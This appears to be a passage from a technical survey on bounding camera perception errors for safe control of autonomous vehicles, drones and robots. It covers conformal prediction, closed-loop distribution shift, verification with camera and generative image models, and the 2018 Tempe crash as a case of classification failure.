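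This extrapolation needs assumptions of its own. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) assumes that the system is Lipschitz continuous, and the theorem behind the fit applies only if the maxima have a limiting distribution. A narrow strip of glare that no sample hits has no effect on the fitted curve. Ian Goodfellow raised a related objection to CLEVER, a method that estimates the robustness of neural networks in this way. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), he argued that CLEVER is unsound because it produces only a statistical approximation of the bound.

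Other researchers are more optimistic. According to *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020), the steepest observed slope, corrected for noise, is close to the true constant with high probability if there is enough data. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) limits the probability that n random samples miss the true constant by more than a tolerance δ to

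3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2d−1))

where d is the number of input variables and κ is a constant that depends on d. For δ = 0.1, the factor δ^(2d−1) is 0.1 with one variable but 0.00001 with three, so "enough data" can quickly become impractical. The engineer must also know κ to turn the formula into a number of images. Conformal prediction avoids smoothness constants altogether, but it guarantees only that a new error falls within the bound with a chosen probability.

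## Error bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound, whatever distribution the errors follow. An engineer collects camera estimates at known true states, sorts the errors by size and uses one near the top of the list as the bound. The guarantee covers the next error only if it comes from the same distribution as those on the list. That condition is hard to meet on a moving vehicle, because a controller that uses the bound may take the vehicle through different states from the ones in the data.

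### The 95th smallest of 99 errors

The engineer first divides the available data in two, using one part to train the neural network and the other, the calibration data, only to measure its errors. Split conformal prediction is named for this division. If the errors were measured on the training images instead, the bound would be too small, since networks usually make smaller errors on those.

Each calibration image gets a score, which is larger when the estimate is worse. The usual score is the distance between the estimate and the true value. The engineer sorts the K scores from smallest to largest, chooses an acceptable failure probability δ, and takes as the bound the score in position

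p = (K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 scores and a failure probability of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.5 m, the next error is at most 0.5 m with probability at least 95%.

The proof only involves counting. The new error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors. If they all come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the bound exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95 in 100. Ties can only raise this probability.

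This argument requires the 100 errors to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. It uses no property of the camera or the network. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but 99 consecutive images from one drive are not exchangeable with an image from the next drive, because neighbouring images share the same light and stretch of road.

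With too few scores, p is larger than K and the bound is infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the minimum for a finite bound:

K ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

The minimum number of calibration scores is 19 for a failure probability of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With the minimum number of scores, the bound is the largest error in the calibration data.

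The engineer may choose any score, as long as the choice does not depend on the calibration data. For the vehicle closing a gap, only overestimates are dangerous, so a sensible score is the estimate minus the true gap. The resulting bound is never larger than the bound from using the absolute error, and it can be much smaller if the camera mostly underestimates the gap.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new errors. An engineer who happens to collect 99 unusually small errors gets a bound that is too small. Lindemann and colleagues describe how much the true coverage varies between calibration sets. With 99 errors, about one set in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors.

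A larger calibration set reduces this variation. To be 95% confident that a particular bound covers at least 95% of new errors, the engineer can take the largest of 59 errors. That bound falls short only if all 59 lie below the 95th percentile of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A formula in the survey based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Hsieh and colleagues also used for their precision figures, needs about 640 errors for the same guarantee.

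### From one image to a whole run

A 95% bound on a single error gives little protection to a vehicle that takes a reading at each of 100 steps in a run. One way to cover the whole run is to use the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. Keeping the total at 5% over 100 equally weighted steps allows each step a failure probability of only 0.05%. A finite bound then needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, and with exactly that many, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Geng and colleagues point out that such bounds become too conservative to be practical as runs get longer.

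Scoring each run by its largest error needs far less data, and 19 runs are enough for the same total risk of 5%. The runs now have to be exchangeable, but the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. With 99 runs, the engineer uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as the bound. With a probability of at least 95%, no error in the next run exceeds it.

A closed-loop proof can use this kind of bound directly. Suppose 99 drives towards the obstacle give a bound of 0.5 m on the overestimate. A controller that aims to stop 2.5 m from the obstacle keeps the gap at 2 m or more for every sequence of errors within this bound. The next drive is therefore safe with a probability of at least 95%, if it is exchangeable with the 99 calibration drives and no longer than they were.

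The disadvantage is that one difficult moment in each run determines the bound for the whole run. Some researchers therefore weight the errors differently at each time step. This is an alternative to the regional bounds that Geng and colleagues use.

### Coverage in each condition

Even a correct 95% bound can fail often in a particular condition. Suppose 90% of drives take place by day and 10% at night. If errors exceed the bound in 1% of the day drives and 41% of the night drives, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which meets the guarantee. Statisticians call the rate at which the bound holds across all drives marginal coverage, and the rate within a given condition conditional coverage.

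According to Lindemann and colleagues, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every input without further assumptions. Conditional coverage can be guaranteed for a limited number of groups, because the engineer can calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 5% at night then requires at least 19 night drives, however many day drives there are.

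Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, use this variant for a simulated follower robot that must keep a leader robot in its camera's view. The follower's perception errors grow when the leader is near the edge of the image. They define three risk groups by how close the leader is to the limits of viewing angle and distance. A run's score in each group is its largest error while the estimated state is in that group. They allow a failure probability of 1% in the most dangerous group, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest. The union bound then guarantees that an entire run is safe with probability at least 44%.

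In 100 simulated runs, the robot kept the leader in view 95 times. Suganda and Hu partly attribute the difference to large errors rarely causing a violation when the leader is well inside the limits. With a single bound calibrated on the safest group, the robot succeeded in only 23 runs because the bound was too small near the edge. With a single bound calibrated on the most dangerous group, it succeeded in 73, since the wide margin often left the safety filter with no permitted command. With no allowance for perception error, it succeeded in only 4.

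### Passing a conformal bound to a barrier controller

*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) combines a conformal bound with a measurement-robust control barrier function. The sensor noise has an unknown distribution that may differ between states but does not change over time.

They calibrate one state at a time. A grid covers the workspace so that every state is within a distance ϵ of a grid point. At each grid point, a simulator generates many noisy measurements, and the quantile rule gives a bound for that point. To cover the states in between, Yang and colleagues take the largest of these bounds and add a smoothness term:

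bound = largest grid-point bound + (L_p × L_q + 1) × ϵ

Conformal prediction accounts for the noise, but covering the space between grid points still requires the Lipschitz constants of the sensor, L_p, and the neural network, L_q. At any fixed state, the error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α.

The controller takes a reading, computes a command and holds it for a short time. This avoids the mathematics of noise that changes continuously. Yang and colleagues choose a margin Δ slightly larger than the bound. If the state never changes faster than F per second, the estimate stays within Δ of the true state for

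(Δ − bound) / F seconds

as long as the original error was within the bound. The filter applies the MR-CBF condition with Δ as the error bound and takes a new reading when this time is up. The main theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays in the safe set during one such interval with a probability of at least 1 − α. Over m intervals, the guarantee is (1 − α)^m.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Glare that blinds the camera for several seconds violates this assumption. The method also has the same weaknesses as the Segway studies: a single measurement must determine the state, the filter must always find a permitted command, and the Lipschitz constants are only estimated from samples.

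The method was tested on a simulated model racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser distances with added noise. The calibration set had 12,500 data points. With α set to 25%, the bound was 0.34 and Δ was 0.35. The car avoided the walls in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 of 100 with an ordinary barrier filter.

The theorem does not explain this success rate. The car could move at up to 1 m/s in each of two directions, or 1.41 m/s diagonally, so each interval lasted at most 7 milliseconds. A 30-second run contains more than 4,200 intervals, and 0.75 to the power of 4,200 is practically zero. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run would require an α of about 0.0012% and about 83,000 measurements at every grid point.

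*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal sets to systems with discrete states and actions. For each observation, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, and a run-time "shield" uses the set to restrict the available actions. The case study is an experimental system that guides aircraft on taxiways.

### From an estimate back to the possible true states

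While driving, a vehicle can use a perception contract only in reverse, to work out which true states are compatible with the estimate. This is simple if the contract is certain to hold. For example, if a camera's estimate is always within 10% of the true gap, a reading of 11 m means the true gap is between 10 and 12.2 m, and the controller has to be safe for every gap in that range.

Even if a camera's estimates are very likely to be accurate at every true gap, a particular reading can be wrong most of the time. Suppose glare makes the camera report 10 m in 2% of images, whatever the true gap, and the camera is accurate otherwise. At any true gap, the estimate is then accurate with a probability of at least 98%. But if the vehicle spends nearly all its time about 3 m from obstacles, almost every reading of 10 m is false.

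Sun and colleagues call their learned reverse relation an inverse perception contract. It is a neural network that takes the vehicle's state and the estimate and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises true values that fall outside the ellipsoid. It also penalises the ellipsoid's volume, because an ellipsoid covering the whole room would always contain the true value but would be useless.

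The researchers tested the contract on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position, and most of the error in the pad's estimated position arose because the camera images lagged behind the motion-capture data. The researchers trained the contract on 5,000 measurements from flights along preset paths. In a test of about 300 measurements with the same camera settings, the reported error rate was 0.19%. The rate rose to 11.05% when they increased the camera's buffer, and with it the lag, because the contract had been trained only on errors from the original configuration.

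The landing procedure requires a precise measurement. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high, the quadcopter flies to it and switches off its motors. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. With the learned contract, the quadcopter landed within the permitted area in all 10 attempts, while a version that treated every estimate as accurate succeeded once.

Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the contract's error rate:

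average training loss + (12·L/a) × √(number of network parameters / number of samples) + a small constant

L is the sensitivity of the contract to its parameters, and a is a setting of the loss function. The network has roughly 11,000 parameters, so with 5,000 samples the square root is about 1.5. The middle term is then below 1 only if L/a is less than about 1/18. For larger values, the formula gives an error rate above 100%, which is uninformative. Conformal prediction could provide a more useful guarantee. Using separate calibration data, the engineer would compute the factor by which each ellipsoid must be scaled to just reach the true value, then scale future ellipsoids by the 95% quantile of these factors.

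Even this guarantee would not apply directly to the landing. The quadcopter lands as soon as an ellipsoid is small enough, and the error rate among small ellipsoids may differ from the average. The procedure also selects the measuring positions, while the training data came from preset paths.

Miao and colleagues use the preimage of a perception contract, the set of true states for which the contract permits the current estimate. To approximate this set, they run a Bayesian neural network many times on the same estimate and collect the outputs, which vary because the network's parameters are random. Their correction picks the riskiest state that is in both this set and the invariant, and passes it to the controller as if it were the true state.

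The safety theorem requires the set to contain the true state. It also requires a risk measure under which any command that keeps a state inside the invariant does the same for every less risky state. The gap vehicle satisfies this condition if smaller gaps count as riskier, since a speed that is safe at 10 m is also safe at 12 m. Steering is more difficult because a car 1.5 m left of the lane centre has to steer right, but the same command may push a car 1.4 m right of the centre out of its lane. Distance from the centre is therefore a valid risk measure only if all the possible states lie on the same side. Miao and colleagues chose the weights of their risk measure by trial and error.

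The cruise-control experiment covered 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real vision system. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those 33 took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

On new test data, the learned sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The logs of the 12 unsuccessful scenarios showed misses, but at a miss rate of nearly 9%, many of the successful scenarios probably had misses too. Whether a miss causes an accident depends partly on when it occurs and how the controller reacts.

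### How using the bound invalidates the data

Calibration data describe the errors that occurred under one controller, so a bound calibrated from them may not hold under another. Suppose the gap vehicle's camera overestimates the gap by 0.3 m when the true gap is 3 m or more, and by 1.5 m when it is smaller. The engineer collects the first data with a cautious controller that aims to stop at 4 m. After each set of drives, the engineer calibrates a new bound and sets the stopping target to 2 m plus that bound.

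| Round | Bound used | Target | Vehicle settles at | Largest error in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 m | 3.7 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 0.3 m | 2.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 3.5 m | 3.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 2.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |

In the second round, the vehicle violates the 2 m requirement even though the engineer applied conformal prediction correctly to the first round's data. More drives in the first round would not have helped, because the cautious controller never brought the vehicle closer than 3 m. In the third round, the wider margin keeps the vehicle away from the large errors, so the new data again yield a small bound. If the engineer keeps recalibrating on only the latest data, the cycle repeats indefinitely.

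The closed-loop distribution shift described in *Perceive With Confidence* affects most studies that calibrate first and design the controller afterwards. Suganda and Hu explicitly make the necessary assumption that the calibration and test runs come from the same controller. But their controller can't run without the calibrated bounds, so the first calibration runs have to come from a different controller.

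Miao and colleagues' results may show the effect in practice. They trained one network on data from a safe controller and used it with three different controllers. The correction restored safety in 6 of the 15 unsafe scenarios for one controller, 12 of 15 for another and all 15 for the third. The results may differ because each controller leads the car through different states, but the controllers may also differ in how much error they tolerate.

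### Recalibrating with the final controller

The most direct remedy is to freeze the controller, including its error bound, and then collect new data with it. If the largest error stays within the bound in all of 59 new runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it will do so in at least 95% of future runs. The new runs must come from the same mix of routes and conditions as future ones, but the controller no longer causes a shift. The guarantee ends if the engineer changes the controller. The engineer could get the same statistical guarantee without a proof about the controller by counting safe runs directly. But measuring errors can reveal a problem before any collision occurs, because the engineer can see when an error exceeds the bound.

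Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow repeated changes by adding a margin for each one. They study a related problem, which they call "chicken-and-egg": a car plans its route using predictions of a pedestrian's movements, and the pedestrian reacts to the route. The car starts with a safety radius around the predicted path that is large enough for its initial plan. After each set of drives, conformal prediction gives a radius q for the current plan. The radius for the next plan is

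q + β × largest change in the car's commands

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian can react to a change. If the assumptions hold, each new plan is safe with the chosen probability before the car has ever driven it, up to a small chance that the calibration data were misleading. The paper also gives conditions under which the radius and the plan converge instead of alternating as in the table.

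For perception error, the margin would be the error's maximum slope S times the largest change in the vehicle's path. If the old bound is 0.3 m, S is 0.4 and the new path stays within 0.5 m of the old one, the new bound is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 m. This method requires S, a smoothness constant that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid. It also fails for the camera in the table, whose error jumps at 3 m and so has no maximum slope.

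Another approach is to calibrate over all states, including those that the current controller never visits. Yang and colleagues' grid does this for a known sensor simulator, and *Perceive With Confidence* does it by using the worst error anywhere in each calibration environment. In the example, the bound would start at 1.5 m and stay there. It would remain valid if the controller changed, but the vehicle would always stop at least 3.2 m from the obstacle, where the camera's error is only 0.3 m.

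### Robust, weighted and adaptive bounds

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the new errors come from a distribution close to the old one. One measure of closeness is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most 2%, a bound with 97% coverage on the old distribution still covers at least 95% of the new errors. Requiring 97% coverage instead of 95% raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 33. If the total variation can be 5% or more, no finite bound guarantees 95% coverage. Between the first two rounds in the table, the total variation is 100%, because every run had a largest error of 0.3 m before the change and 1.5 m after it.

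The engineer must also know the size of the shift in advance. Estimating it from data requires runs with the new controller, and those runs could instead serve as new calibration data.

Weighted conformal prediction applies when a new controller changes how often the vehicle visits each state, but the distribution of perception errors in each state stays the same. The engineer gives more weight to calibration errors from states that the new controller visits more often. The guarantee remains at 95% if the ratios of the new frequencies to the old ones are known. Weighting cannot make up for missing data. In the example, the first set of drives contains no gaps under 3 m, so it provides no calibration errors for those gaps.

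Adaptive conformal prediction updates the error bound while the system is running. When an error exceeds the bound, the method lowers the allowed failure probability, which widens the bound; otherwise, it raises the probability slightly. With a 5% target and a learning rate of 0.01, each miss lowers the probability by 0.95 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05, so the changes balance at one miss in every 20 steps. Lindemann and colleagues note that this method requires no assumption about how the distribution changes but gives a weaker guarantee.

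*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) combines adaptive conformal prediction with barrier functions for robots whose motion is subject to unknown noise. The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, so the misses may all occur in a row, for example while the robot is passing an obstacle. With the numbers above and a starting value of 5%, the average coverage is at least 89% over 100 steps and 94.4% over 1,000.

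This method is harder to apply to a camera. A robot can measure motion noise by comparing its predicted position with the position it reaches, but it can detect a perception error only if it learns the true value. It therefore needs a second, more accurate sensor, or has to wait until later measurements reveal where it was. Until it learns the true value, it cannot adjust the bound to account for the error.

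## Error bounds from models of the camera and the scene

Smoothness bounds and calibration both start from measured errors at known states. An engineer can instead model how each state produces an image. A neural network verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole set of inputs, then checks the perception network on every image the model can produce. It proves that

|estimator( model(x, z) ) − x| ≤ b for every state x in the operating domain and every z in Z

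Here z stands for the environment parameters that the model includes, and Z is their permitted range.

The gap vehicle shows the idea without a neural network. Suppose the obstacle carries a white board 0.5 m wide. An object's width in an image is its real width times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 100 pixels, the board appears 50/x pixels wide at a gap of x metres. The software rounds this width to a whole number n and reports a gap of 50/n metres. When n is 8, the estimate is 6.25 m, but the true gap can be as small as 50/8.5 = 5.88 m. This overestimate of 0.37 m is the largest error at any gap between 2 and 6 m, including gaps that were never tested. The controller that aims to stop at 2.5 m tolerates errors of up to 0.5 m and keeps the gap between 2 and 6 m, so the vehicle is safe.

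The proof depends on the board's width. A replacement board 45 cm wide would appear 9 pixels wide at 5 m. The software would then report 5.56 m, and the error would exceed the tolerable 0.5 m.

### Cameras described by geometry

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) applies this geometry to aircraft landing. It uses the pinhole model, which traces a straight line from each point of the runway through a single opening onto the image. The researchers write this model as a neural network and connect it to the controller's network, so that the combined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a control command. Existing verifiers can then analyse it without a separate description of the possible images.

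Habeeb, Deka and colleagues take a second geometric approach in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, using a synthetic 3D scene. They look for regions of space where the camera records identical images, so a controller that acts on the image alone gives the same command throughout each region. They evaluated this on a model of a road-following drone. To handle larger regions, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) introduced interval images, which represent all the images from a region at once. If the result is too imprecise, the algorithm refines it.

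Storing a separate range for each pixel can add images that no camera position produces. Suppose the right edge of a white marking may fall anywhere across three neighbouring pixels. The marking then covers none of them, the first, the first two or all three, so there are four possible images. Separate ranges allow eight, including one with a hole in the marking. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids some of these extra images by using shared variables for all pixels, much as a zonotope does for states. However, its learned image model produces only one image per state, so it leaves out variation in lighting and weather.

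### Runway images from a trained generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn such variation from examples. One network, the generator, produces images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from the training images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN to replace the wing camera of a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

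The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Most verifiers cannot handle the layers of a typical image generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate one.

The verification covered positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees, divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering command over all states and latent values. A reachability calculation then used these ranges. This method needs no separate error bound, but the same search could produce one by maximising the difference between the estimated and true position in each cell.

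The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the runway's edge and point outwards.

These guarantees cover only the generator's images, and Katz and colleagues narrowed that set after seeing their first results. The two latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced visible flaws when either was near the ends of its range, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. Excluding flawed images is reasonable, but the verifier cannot check whether the restriction also excluded realistic ones.

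Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) obtained tighter results for the same aircraft in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They included the equations of motion in the analysis, which preserves the link between state and command, and analysed two control steps at once. The region that the aircraft finally stays in shrank from 661 cells to 240. The one-step version of their method took 51 hours of computing, and the two-step version took 3,955.

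### Braking for a stationary car

Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system that uses 32-by-32-pixel images. The smaller version has a total of eight convolutional layers in its generator and controller. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

Analysing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 m away that was barely moving. Each cell is 60 cm long. If the car may have just crossed into the next cell after a 0.05-second step, the analysis allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at the far end. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance a whole cell per step and reach the obstacle in about five seconds, although the real car would stop within a few centimetres. Analysing three steps at once reduced this effect. Running the controller less often also reduced it, because the car then moves further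 in each step relative to the cell length.

Akinwande and colleagues later resolved every cell for the same generator at 20 commands per second. They obtained more than half of their safety proofs by working backwards from the collision states. They also replaced the GAN with a stochastic world model, a small image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities. The braking study has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

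| Study | Generator and images | Commands per second | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GAN, grey | 20 | 26.7% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | GAN, grey | 10 | 57.4% | 35.2% | 7.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Larger GAN, colour | 10 | 57.1% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | GAN, grey | 20 | 65.4% | 34.6% | 0% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | World model, colour | 20 | 46.8% | 35.0% | 18.3% |

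At 10 commands per second, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours for the grey images and 3,609 for the colour ones. Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 GPU-hours for the grey GAN and 550 for the world model. Nearly all of the unresolved cells in the last row are ones they had not yet analysed, and they expect the full analysis to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The results for the GANs cover much less variation than they appear to in the table. By design, the GAN's four latent variables each follow a standard normal distribution, so values around 1 are common, but the verification allows only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four variables fall in this range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proof covers almost none of the images that the GAN can produce at a given distance.

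The world model covers the full range of sun altitudes, a condition an engineer can understand and check. The analysis allows the sun to move from the horizon to overhead between two images, which makes the proof more conservative than necessary. But the model's inputs do not include rain or fog, so the proof does not cover them.

The world model has only 28,591 parameters, but the perception network also has to be easy to verify. Akinwande and colleagues used 10 GPU-hours on each of two perception networks, and verified 120 cells for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters and 10 cells for an attention network with 1.73 million. The smaller network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m for the larger one.

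### Training an estimator on its own camera model

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* starts with a camera model and trains the perception network to match it. The network takes black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels and estimates the camera's position and three viewing angles relative to a flat object of known shape.

The camera model represents the object as polygons. It projects their corners with the pinhole formula and then decides for each pixel whether it lies inside a polygon. For each edge i, it computes a number aᵢ that is positive if the pixel is on one side of the edge and negative if it is on the other. A pixel inside the polygon is on the same side of every edge, so that

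|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| = |a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ|

Simple neural network units can compute absolute values, so the whole camera model can be written as a network. Its weights come from the object's dimensions and the camera's specifications rather than from training.

The estimator has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The researchers tested it on a grid of 1.58 million camera poses for a traffic sign and 5.83 million for a small copy of a runway marking. Neighbouring poses were 5 cm and 5 degrees apart. At the reported rendering speeds, the images take about an hour and a half for the sign and two days for the marking, while photographing millions of poses would be impractical. A smoothness argument extends the result to poses between grid points:

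bound = largest grid error + (grid spacing + δ) × (L_model × L_estimator + 1)

L_model and L_estimator are Lipschitz constants, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. For the sign, at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 m, the stated bound is 43 cm and 21.8 degrees. For the runway marking, at 1.2 to 4 m, it is 2.03 m and 31.5 degrees. The largest error on the grid accounts for most of each position bound, so a finer grid would hardly tighten either one.

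The theorem does not support these numbers, because a camera model with black-and-white pixels has no finite Lipschitz constant. When an edge crosses a pixel, the pixel switches from 0 to 1, however little the camera moves. The researchers use L_model = 1, which would mean that movements of less than a millimetre never change the image, and neither would a long series of them. The product of the two constants for the sign, 0.165, is also implausible. Moving the camera by 1 m would then change the estimated position by at most 17 cm, so the estimator could not be accurate.

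The errors at the grid poses are still useful evidence, but the argument for the poses in between needs correcting. One way would be to calculate how many pixels can switch between neighbouring poses. The paper's further tests on synthetic images do not cover the poses in between, since the researchers drew the test poses from the same grid.

On the sign, a standard geometric method called IPPE, with outlier rejection, had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57 mm for the neural network. But the geometric method found no acceptable pose in 16% of the images, and its angle errors reached 66 degrees. The network always returned an estimate, and its angle errors never exceeded 12 degrees in this test.

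### When a real image differs from the model's images

No proof over generated images applies directly to a real image that the model cannot produce. If the real image is close to a generated one, the engineer can extend the bound:

error on real image ≤ b + L_estimator × distance to the nearest generated image of the same state

For black-and-white images, the distance is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. If a sign's edge is 200 pixels long and appears 3 pixels away from its modelled position, 600 pixels differ and the distance is about 24.5. The pose-estimation paper uses this extension for camera noise. The extension covers any pattern of wrong pixels up to a chosen number, but a large obstruction or a general change in lighting can make more pixels wrong than that.

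Katz and colleagues measured this distance for their training images by searching the generator's latent range for the closest match to each one. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black. In this way, they found a faulty generator that produced only views between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have left out every image with a dash in view. With the generator they used, the worst match only had the edge line at a slightly wrong angle. However, the generator had learned to imitate these images, so the distances give little information about other runways or weather.

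Akinwande and colleagues tested the models on simulator images held out of training. The world model's root-mean-square error was 0.118 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the colour GAN. The world model had an advantage because it received the true altitude of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at zero. An error of 0.118 is large for a proof. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 6.5. If the perception network's Lipschitz constant were 0.1 m per unit of distance, the error bound would have to grow by 0.65 m.

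Pixel differences can also be misleading, because a badly drawn sky may barely affect a network's estimates while a small shift in a lane marking changes them a lot. Katz and colleagues therefore compared the network's estimates on true and generated images and found similar errors on both. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the distribution of state estimates instead of the images, with a range for each uncertain probability. After verifying the system with this model, the researchers use data from a new environment to judge how well the model's probabilities still fit.

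The taxiing and braking studies used only simulated images. The pose-estimation study also used a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, and a motion-capture system that measured the true pose. The corners of the sign in the camera's images were up to about 3 pixels from their modelled positions. The camera recorded 1,320 frames of a cluttered scene with the runway marking, and the paper shows results for 12 of them, all within the stated bounds. But the camera's position varied by only 20 cm in each of two directions, so any guess within that region would satisfy a 2 m bound.

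### Comparing the two assumptions

A direct error bound is the assumption that the network's estimate of the true state is never off by more than b. A proof based on an image model assumes that the model can produce every real image, or one close enough to it. Together with the verifier's result, this assumption implies an error bound, but the bound can hold even when the assumption is false. For example, if the model draws the sky wrong but the network ignores the sky, the network makes the same errors on the model's images as on real ones. The assumption about images is therefore stronger. It is also harder to test, because it concerns hundreds or thousands of pixel values instead of one or two errors.

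An assumption based on a model of the camera and the scene still has practical advantages. It does not depend on the perception network, so engineers can retrain the network and run the verifier again without collecting new images. In a geometric model, the assumption also consists of separate quantities that engineers can measure, such as the width of the board and the focal length of the camera.

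A learned generator has no such parts to measure, so engineers can only compare its images with real ones at a sample of states and conditions. This sample has the same gaps as any other test data. If they have enough real images with known states to show that the generator is accurate, they could use those images to measure the perception errors directly.

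## Missed objects, wrong classes and other errors without a size

An error bound limits the difference between an estimate and a true value, so it doesn't apply when either is missing. There is no estimate for a pedestrian the camera misses, and no true value for a phantom obstacle it reports. A wrong class label has both, but the difference between "bicycle" and "pedestrian" is not a number. If the software swaps the tracks of two cars that pass close to each other, both reported positions may be exact, but the software attaches each car's past motion to the other and predicts the wrong paths.

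The same mistake can count as an error with or without a size. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 5 m from where one is standing. If the evaluation software matches the report to the real pedestrian, the mistake is a position error of 5 m. Otherwise, it counts as both a missed pedestrian and a phantom one, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out.

An engineer could express a miss as a distance error by treating "no obstacle" as a reading at the limit of the camera's range, for example 60 m. If the true gap were 3 m, the error would be 57 m. No useful controller could be safe under an error bound that large, because the vehicle would have to treat every road that looks empty as blocked.

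A frozen camera image causes an error that can be measured but keeps growing. Suppose the gap vehicle aims to stop at 2.5 m and its image freezes at a gap of 6 m. The speed stays at 1.75 m/s, so the error exceeds half a metre after 0.29 seconds. The vehicle crosses the 2 m line after 2.3 seconds and hits the obstacle after 3.4 seconds. A fixed bound is possible only if the engineer can limit how long an image stays frozen.

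### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the software's record of the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

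| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
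| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an object of class "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was walking across the road. A bound on position error cannot describe this failure, because the software would have mispredicted her path even with perfectly accurate positions.

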